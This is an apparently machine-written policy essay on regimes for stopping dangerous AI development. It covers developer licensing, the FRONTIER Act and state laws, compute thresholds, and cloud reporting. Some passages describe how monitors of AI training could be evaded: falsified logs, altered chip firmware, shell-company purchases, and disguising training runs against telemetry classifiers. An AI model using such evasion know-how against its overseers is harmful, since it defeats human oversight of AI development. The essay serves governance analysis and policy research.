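# Regimes for stopping dangerous AI development, from developer licensing to monitoring of individuals

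## What would a regime against dangerous AI have to watch?

A nonproliferation regime for artificial intelligence is a set of rules and checks meant to stop people from building a dangerous AI capability or passing it to others who should not have it. The name comes from nuclear weapons policy, where most states have promised not to build bombs and let inspectors check their nuclear material. Only parts of such a regime exist for AI. The European Union puts extra duties on companies that train very large models, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Researchers and campaigners have proposed further measures, up to a worldwide halt. Their proposals differ in who would enforce them, how long they would last, and how much monitoring they would require, which matters to people far outside the industry.

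Those who want to stop some AI development usually fear one or more of three outcomes. The first is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The second is misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as by mounting a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. The third is a seizure of power by a government, company or small group whose AI gives it surveillance, propaganda or military strength that nobody else can check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, name all three but worry most about loss of control, which they think could end in human extinction. Experts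 disagree widely about how likely this is.

### How a model comes to exist

A regulator's options for monitoring AI depend on how developers make it. A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. In inference, which comes afterwards, a computer uses the trained model to answer a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to hold them can run the model without training it again.

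A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's extra duties, for example, start at 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising findings by Bengio and colleagues.

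A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100 days on about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit. This assumes that the developer keeps the chips working at 40% of their peak rate, which is roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give 10.2 kilowatts as the draw of a machine with eight H100s. At that rate the run needs about 37 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, which is as much as tens of thousands of American homes use.

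### Why chips are easier to find than ideas

A regime could watch developers, the compute they use, the chips, the data centres that house them, researchers, or model weights. Sastry and colleagues compared most of these by whether an outsider can detect them, keep people from using them and measure them, and by whether they come from only a few suppliers. They rated compute high on all four. A 37-megawatt data centre needs permits, a grid connection and a cooling plant that shows up in satellite images. Its owner can cut off a user by closing an account, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sold.

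Ideas are hard to monitor and control. An algorithm that a laboratory keeps secret is hard to detect from outside, and once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it for free and nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues borrow the phrase "copy problem" for this. Researchers are easier to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced work. But officials cannot measure what a person knows, and privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far they can try.

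As long as only a few companies hold the weights of the best models, a regulator knows where to look for them. But weights are files that an insider can copy or a hacker can steal, and running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. Some developers also publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download for free. In October 2026, the *Leading AI companies* page from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, placed the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that a regulator confines to a few companies this winter will be free to download by next summer, unless the rules also cover developers who publish weights.

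The case for watching chips also has weak points. The ratings by Sastry and colleagues are judgements, and they admit that their focus on deep learning, the compute-hungry method behind today's models, tilts the comparison towards compute. Builders can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. Over four years that is a factor of 81, which would shrink the 29,000-chip run above to about 360 chips, few enough for one room. The biggest developers would still be visible because they would by then be training something larger, but a latecomer repeating an old run might go unnoticed.

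### Earlier ways of sorting the options

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on United States law, sorts controls by whether they apply to hardware, the creation of frontier systems, or the dissemination of those systems, which it calls proliferation. Under the scheme it describes, the government would both track and license hardware and creation, but would only license dissemination. This difference makes sense because officials can require a company to ask before it releases weights, but have little hope of tracking the copies afterwards. The division is useful to lawyers, since different statutes cover selling a chip and publishing a model, but it does not distinguish rules that affect a few companies from rules that affect millions of people.

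*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts verification methods by the consent they require. These methods let one party become justifiably confident that another is keeping the rules. The paper lists ten, aimed at detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres.

Five of the ten monitoring methods that Wasil and colleagues consider need little or no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing by satellite or aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, analysis of customs data, and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The remaining two require chips designed to report their location or to signal when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Each method has a known workaround. An evader can pump a data centre's heat into a lake, buy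 through shell companies, falsify logs, move the work to an organisation that never registered as an AI developer, or alter a chip's firmware. Wasil and colleagues therefore want to use several methods at once, so that one can catch what another misses. They leave the detection of forbidden inference to later work, which is a large gap if the worry is a stolen model.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chip, are the least developed. The American, European and British approaches that Ansari reviews have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves.

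Whether a monitoring method needs consent is a good guide to what two rival governments might accept, but a weaker guide to how it affects the people being watched. Wasil and colleagues class both satellites and whistleblowers as needing no permission, yet a satellite photographs a cooling plant, while a whistleblower scheme pays employees to inform on their employer.

### The parts of invasiveness

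A regime's invasiveness depends on how many people it watches, how much it learns about them, how continuously it watches them, and whether they can refuse. A rule can be harsh in one of these respects and mild in another, so it is useful to assess each separately.

The simplest difference between regimes is how many parties they would have to watch. A licensing office might deal with a dozen companies, whereas a rule about which models people may run on home computers would reach hundreds of millions of households. Regimes vary just as much in how much detail they collect. A meter on the power line shows that somebody is computing a great deal, while an inspector who reads the training code sees trade secrets.

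Wasil and colleagues distinguish inspections by how continuous they are: periodic visits, "challenge" inspections that a suspicious party can demand at short notice, and continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site at all times. How often to inspect is partly a political question. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a guess at how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from an instrument. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

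Forms of monitoring also differ in how easily a developer can refuse them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, so a developer can decline. Under a licence, a developer can refuse only by giving up the licensed activity, and satellite observation can't be refused at all.

Finally, a regime has to settle what information leaves the site. Inspectors might take raw data, such as logs, code and customer records, or only the answer to a question like "did any run here exceed the limit?" Wasil and colleagues suggest enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to show what tasks the chips perform. Daley calls this requirement filterability, and adds that the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Filterability would make inspection much more tolerable, though Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone can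 achieve it against a hostile state. Even a long series of yes-or-no answers could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the rival can store the answers until it has better tools for reading them.

### Five levels

The proposals can be ranked in five levels, from the fewest people watched to the most. Published counts give a rough idea of the numbers involved. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025, and they came from about a dozen frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined capacity of about 20 million H100 chips, and that the five developers with the most compute had access to less than half of what was then running. Ownership is more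 concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%.

| Level | Who is watched | Roughly how many | What officials learn | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing developers | Frontier developers | A dozen companies, perhaps a few dozen | Who plans to train a large model, and with what safeguards | Developers who never apply; other countries; stolen weights |
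| 2. Compute reporting | The same developers, and the cloud companies that rent them chips | Dozens of companies | The size and timing of large training runs | False figures; runs split among providers; runs below the threshold |
| 3. Chip tracking | Makers, sellers and owners of AI chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Where chips are and who holds them | Chips sold earlier; faked locations; what the chips compute |
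| 4. Data-centre inspection | Operators and their staff, possibly their customers | About 140 sites above 100 megawatts in 2023, more now | Whether chips are training or running models, and on what scale | Hidden or small sites; copied weights running elsewhere |
| 5. Monitoring individuals | AI researchers; in the widest version, the public | Tens of thousands of researchers at most; hundreds of millions of users | Who works on what, and who runs which models | People working in secret or abroad; ideas already in print |

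Level 5 ranges from interviewing a few thousand specialists, which resembles the vetting that weapons scientists already accept, to watching everyone who runs a model. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Few people explicitly propose watching everyone, but some arguments imply it. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some inventions could be so destructive and so easy to use that only very extensive policing would contain them.

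Governments can combine levels, and some levels hardly work alone. Inspectors need a chip register to know which buildings to visit, and the register is more useful when someone can check it on site. A licence can require its holder to report compute.

A control with a higher number is not necessarily more effective. A licence that obliges a company to guard its weights may do more to prevent theft than a register of every chip on earth, because a thief needs few chips. Interviews with domestic researchers will not reveal a rival state's data centre, but a satellite might.

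A regime's place on the scale is also a poor guide to how much it threatens liberty. Licensing requires watching almost nobody, yet it lets a few officials decide who may build a powerful technology. The machines in data centres answer the private questions of millions of people, so an inspector with raw access to them could learn far more about people's lives than one who interviews ten thousand researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the monitoring in their own draft, though they think an unrestrained race would concentrate power more. Sastry and colleagues, who favour monitoring compute, would exempt small-scale computing, in part to protect privacy. That exemption becomes harder to keep as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

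## What does licensing AI developers achieve?

At level 1, officials deal only with frontier developers. Rules at this level can take four different forms, though people often call them all "licensing". Under registration, a developer tells the government that it exists and what it is building. A transparency duty requires a developer to publish how it manages risks and to report accidents. A power to block lets an official stop a particular model after finding it dangerous. Licensing in the strict sense forbids an activity until the government permits it.

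Both a licensing requirement and a government power to block releases can keep an AI model off the market, but licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under a blocking power the government has to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for a new model, the release therefore goes ahead under a blocking power but not under a licensing requirement. As of December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, and most of the federal proposals wouldn't either.

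### The case from 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They began from three problems: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from getting harmful results out of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread beyond the developer that first built them.

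If all of that is true, punishment after the fact comes too late, because a fine does not retrieve published weights and no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcing the standards. The strictest means they discussed was licensing, in which a government might require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. They warned that a badly run regime could slow innovation or serve the companies it regulated. American legislators have since taken up much of the reporting proposal but not licensing.

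### How a licence would work

The closest thing to a detailed licensing design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It does not license developers, but it contains most of the parts that a licence would need.

A licensing law first has to define who must apply. The FRONTIER Act starts from a compute threshold and then sorts developers by revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because both conditions must be met, a laboratory that raised several billion dollars but sold nothing would stay out of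 the large tier, even if it trained the world's strongest model. It would have to file little more than incident reports until it deployed something. This would be a serious gap in a licensing law, since outsiders know least about laboratories with no products.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives also lets the official in charge raise these thresholds but not lower them. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, as it has so far, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

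A licence application could be based on the "frontier AI framework" that the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and follow. In it, the developer states what level of capability it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for that level, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It also describes how it protects the weights from theft and how it would respond to an accident. An application to train a model would presumably also need to include details such as the planned size and location of the run and the results that would make the developer stop. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but a developer would not have to wait for anyone to approve its framework. A new entrant to the large tier would have at least 90 days to publish one and could train models during that time.

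Somebody then has to test the model. The developer knows it best but has the most to gain if it passes. A government laboratory has no such interest, but it needs staff who could earn far more in industry. The FRONTIER Act would give the job of checking very large developers to private "independent verification organisations", the only bodies it would license. An applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods, its plan for keeping them up to date, its procedure for correcting faults, and the qualifications of its staff. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.

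The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had pointed out the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But the developer chooses which verifier to hire, and a lenient one may attract more business. Company auditors and credit-rating agencies work under a similar arrangement, and both performed poorly before the collapse of Enron and the crash of 2008. The bill tries to limit the problem with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are.

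#### Before training or before release?

The effect of a licence depends on when the developer must obtain it. Before training, there is no model to test, so an official can judge only the developer's security, competence and plans for stopping. By the time of release, the official can test the model, but it could already have been stolen, and the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. A licence that applies only at release therefore does nothing about theft during development or about a model that escapes control inside the laboratory.

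Drug regulation combines advance notice with required approval. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it needs the agency's approval. An AI regulator could similarly require a short notice period before training and a full review before release.

The analogy with drugs weakens after approval, because a drug remains the same molecule, whereas a developer may retrain a model or give it new tools every few weeks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" includes publishing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment, but the Act leaves the exact criteria to the Commerce Department. In a licensing regime, those criteria would determine how often a company has to stop and wait for approval. Tight criteria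 will create a queue at the regulator, but if they are too loose, a developer can get a weak model approved and then improve it without another review.

#### Refusal, appeal and revocation

Under American administrative law, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before withdrawing the licence, unless the violation is wilful or public safety requires faster action. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar procedure for its emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Used in succession, the two orders could stop a model for about four and a half months without a renewal.

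Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Under licensing, the developer would have the burden of proof when it applied. A judge who doubted both sides' evidence might well overturn an order but uphold the refusal of a licence.

Revoking a license works well if the model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Revocation achieves almost nothing once the weights are public, so the case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for models whose weights will be released.

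### What American law requires now

The table gives the status of the main state and federal measures. A "duty of care" is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

| Measure | Latest known status | Main requirement | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety protocols; incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025; amended March 2026 | Much the same as California's | No |
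| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted mid-2026 | The same, plus outside audits from 2028 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Voluntary government testing | No, and it authorises none |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | In two House committees since July | Registration, audits, emergency orders | Only for verifiers |
| Senate draft | Unpublished; talks at a standstill in late September | Duty of care; power to block models | Not as reported |
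| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026; not law | A ban, and a pause until a new agency has rules | Possibly, after the pause |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December. The two laws initially differed in their definitions, duties and penalties, but a March 2026 amendment brought New York's close to California's, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois statute closely follows both. All three laws require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). Developers that meet these requirements can train and release any model without seeking approval.

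*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helps to explain why the three are so similar. The most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that passed mirror what the industry already did. The laws are therefore weak evidence about licensing. They show that companies will put up with compulsory disclosure when it resembles their existing practice, but give little indication of whether a state could make a company give up a model it wanted to release.

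#### The White House reviews

Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of AI models. Agencies are to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

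A capability test is in one respect a better trigger than a compute threshold, because it measures what people are worried about. But a developer can't be sure whether its model counts until somebody runs the test, which here is secret. The order's definition is also based on hacking ability, so a model that was mainly dangerous in biology could fall outside it. Google, Microsoft and xAI were already letting the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine models before release, and The Next Web points out that a company in a hurry can opt out.

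#### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any state law. Its ordinary penalties reach $1 million per violation per day. One continuing violation could therefore cost up to $365 million a year, about a tenth of what the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI annually. A company might pay that to stay ahead in a race. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The bill would also bar states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier House draft the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect minors, but they could not impose stronger versions of its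 duties if those proved too weak.

As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees. The bill will lapse unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block certain models, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether developers would need approval before releasing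 a model. The blocking power would amount to a licensing requirement if developers had to submit every advanced model and wait for an answer, but it would be much weaker if they could release a model unless the government intervened. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress.

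A far more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and "model review processes" in place. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, a person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it.

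Neither the ban nor the pause is a licence, because nobody could get permission under either. Any licence would come afterwards. If the agency's review ends in approval or refusal, developers would need permission both to build and to deploy advanced models, the full regime that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023. The summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gives the pause no fixed length. An administration hostile to AI could prolong it by never finishing the rules, and a friendly one could write minimal rules in a month. Gizmodo reports that a separate Sanders bill would halt data-centre construction until Congress passes several laws, including one that requires government approval of AI systems before release. This is a clearer call for a licence, though it leaves the design to a later law.

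### Are the objections any good?

Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill complain first about its definitions. The bill would count a system as superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Current models already outperform most people at many kinds of written work, so a prosecutor could argue that they qualify. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The objection seems right about this wording, because a developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance whether the bill covers its system.

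The objection has less force against licensing in general. A company that is unsure whether it needs a licence can ask the agency, which can answer before anyone has broken the law. Legislators can also set the boundary using measurable quantities, as the FRONTIER Act does with compute, revenue and spending, though these only roughly track danger. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress. As AI writes more of the code at AI companies, someone will have to decide how much help from a model such a ban allows.

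In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubt that the government has the technical staff or the agreed standards to run such schemes well. They also point out that the goals people set for AI regulation, such as safety, accuracy, fairness and privacy, often conflict, so a regulator can't achieve them all.

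A narrow licence avoids part of this problem. The FRONTIER Act covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or loss of control. It does not cover fairness or everyday accuracy. But the bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone would have to weigh a possible cancer treatment against, say, a one in a thousand chance of a disaster, and no test would let them estimate either the benefit or the risk with much confidence.

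The bill addresses the shortage of expertise by using private verifiers, which can pay more than the civil service and hire faster. The government then needs fewer experts, but it still needs some very good ones, because the Under Secretary must decide whether a verifier's methods are good enough, and that takes much of the same knowledge. Voluntary testing could help to train these experts before a licence depends on their judgement, which I think is one of the better arguments for the current White House programme.

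Licensing also raises the cost of entry, and Guha and colleagues worry about its effect on competition. The direct costs look small for large developers. A company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier has spent at least $1 billion in three years, so even a $10 million compliance bill would add at most 1%. Delay could cost more. If a regulator held up a training run on 29,000 H100s for 30 days, and each chip rents for about $2 an hour, the idle chips would cost about $42 million, although the developer could probably use them for something else. The startup advocacy group Engine points out in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on top of them. A startup could suddenly lose its product if its supplier lost its licence.

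OpenAI's position suggests that the biggest developers can manage the burden. It endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar efforts, and The Decoder reports that the company has called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI may have done this out of concern for safety, or because it expects smaller rivals to find the rules harder to meet.

### Who stays outside

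Licensing works best on a company with a known address, assets to lose and executives who can be deterred by the threat of prison. The leading American developers all fit that description. They also tend to reach new capabilities first, so a licensing office would be watching the companies where an unfamiliar danger is most likely to appear. The office could require them to secure their model weights, test models before internal use and stop when a test goes badly. These powers may be most of what a government needs to prevent accidents caused by haste or carelessness.

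Foreign developers are harder to control through licensing. A country can bar an unlicensed company from selling to its residents, and the FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce". But an American official can't stop a training run in another country, and Americans can download a model published abroad. If the government kept an American model with a new hacking ability off the market, defenders might have about half a year to repair their systems before an open model caught up, judging by the lag Epoch AI measured. That delay would be useful, and much longer than the 30 days in the White House programme, but holding the ability back for good would require other governments to apply similar rules.

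Thieves and covert developers do not apply for licences. Heavy penalties may deter an engineer at a known company from joining a secret project, but they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Even at home, a penalty deters only if there is a fair chance of getting caught, and a regulator cannot identify unlicensed developers from a list of licence holders. Without another source of information, the regulator would learn of an unlicensed training run from a whistleblower, a developer's boast or an accident. A cloud company that rents out the chips might notice much sooner because it has to bill the customer using them.

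## What do reports on computing power reveal?

At level 2, developers report their large training runs to officials, and the cloud companies that rent out AI chips report who their largest customers are and how much computing power those customers use. Officials can check the two sets of reports against each other.

### How big is a training run?

A developer can work out roughly how much compute a run will need before starting it. The usual rule of thumb is:

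training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, often short words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the prediction. That adds about four operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

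Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their peak rate, this takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and costs about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The example reaches 63% of that threshold, and would exceed it if the developer used 24 trillion tokens instead of 15. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Most of these duties don't apply to models below the threshold, though their developers must still keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

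In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about 16 times the size of the example. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above the threshold that they had begun or planned, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

People disagree about which computing to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine the model with further training. A recital in the EU Act counts this refinement and any computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training. When they wrote, refinement usually added only about 1% to the total, and other companies often did it long after the model's release. Developers have since put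 much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Leaving this out now would exempt a sizeable share of some developers' computing.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company has to know a good deal about its customers' computing just to bill them and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers already collect, drawing on their privacy policies and on interviews with six of them. The table follows the paper's classification.

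| Information | Does the provider collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting the chips | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute a customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many chips are working on one job | Partly, at some cost in speed |
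| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Training or inference, and roughly how much | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Which model the customer is building, and from what | Providers normally cannot look |

Billing records alone can rule out most customers. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental period gives a ceiling on the computation a customer could have done. Over 100 days, the ceiling for 29,000 H100s is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though they would complete only about 10^26 FLOP in a real training run, which operates well below peak speed. A customer renting fewer than about 11,600 H100s for the same period could not have reached 10^26 FLOP even at the usual peak speed. Only a few customers anywhere rent more than that, so a provider could check each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns the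 company. Heim and colleagues compare this to the extra checks banks make on high-risk clients.

A customer with a high ceiling might be training a model, serving a finished one to millions of users, or simulating the weather, so the provider has to classify the workload to find out which. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, sends data between them in regular patterns, and exchanges little with the outside internet. They cite classifiers that identified different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy, but warn that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

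Reports on computing power don't reveal some facts that a regulator might want. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cloud company could have measured the size of such a training run without knowing that the data was biological. It also can't confirm that a customer ran a promised safety test unless it reads the customer's code or the chips can provide reliable records of what they ran.

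#### Telling training from inference

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers work on customers who try to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They ran 162 different workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine basic readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals the customer's code or data. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate in detecting whether a chip was training a model.

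The researchers then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. It usually caught disguises it had not seen before, including at least 99.6% of those that spread the work over several chips. It did worst against an evader who had studied its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87% of disguises. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on it, and this extra work is hard to hide without slowing the training.

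These results are encouraging for cloud monitoring, but the experiments used at most eight chips at a time, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. A provider that ran it on 10,000 such jobs could expect about 300 false alarms, so it makes sense to find the very large jobs from the billing records first and classify only those.

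The readings are also worthless if the suspect can change them. A cloud customer controls only its own software, but a company that owns its data centre controls the machines that take the readings and could send false ones. An inspector could use a separate sensor instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, and all but one failed almost completely against an improved detector. But somebody has to enter the building to fit the probe, and probably to guard it, so it is a tool for inspectors rather than a form of reporting.

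### Two American proposals

The Biden administration proposed rules for both kinds of report. The first, in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The rule was meant to keep foreign hackers and rivals off American machines, so it did not cover domestic customers. An American start-up secretly training a dangerous model would have gone unreported. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

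The second proposal, in September 2024, would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. Under the terms described in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a company would have reported any model above 10^26 FLOP and any fast-networked cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, covering its plans for the next six months. Including cluster owners was an improvement on customer identification, since a company that buys its own chips has no cloud provider to report on it.

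The threshold for reporting clusters was rather high, however. It corresponds to 100,000 H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second per chip. A company with 29,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days while staying well below the threshold. Officials would have depended on that company to report the run.

Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal rested mainly on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order was revoked four months after the proposal, but the Act remains in force. A future administration might therefore be able to revive the proposal without new legislation, though companies could challenge that use of the Act in court.

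### The European duty in practice

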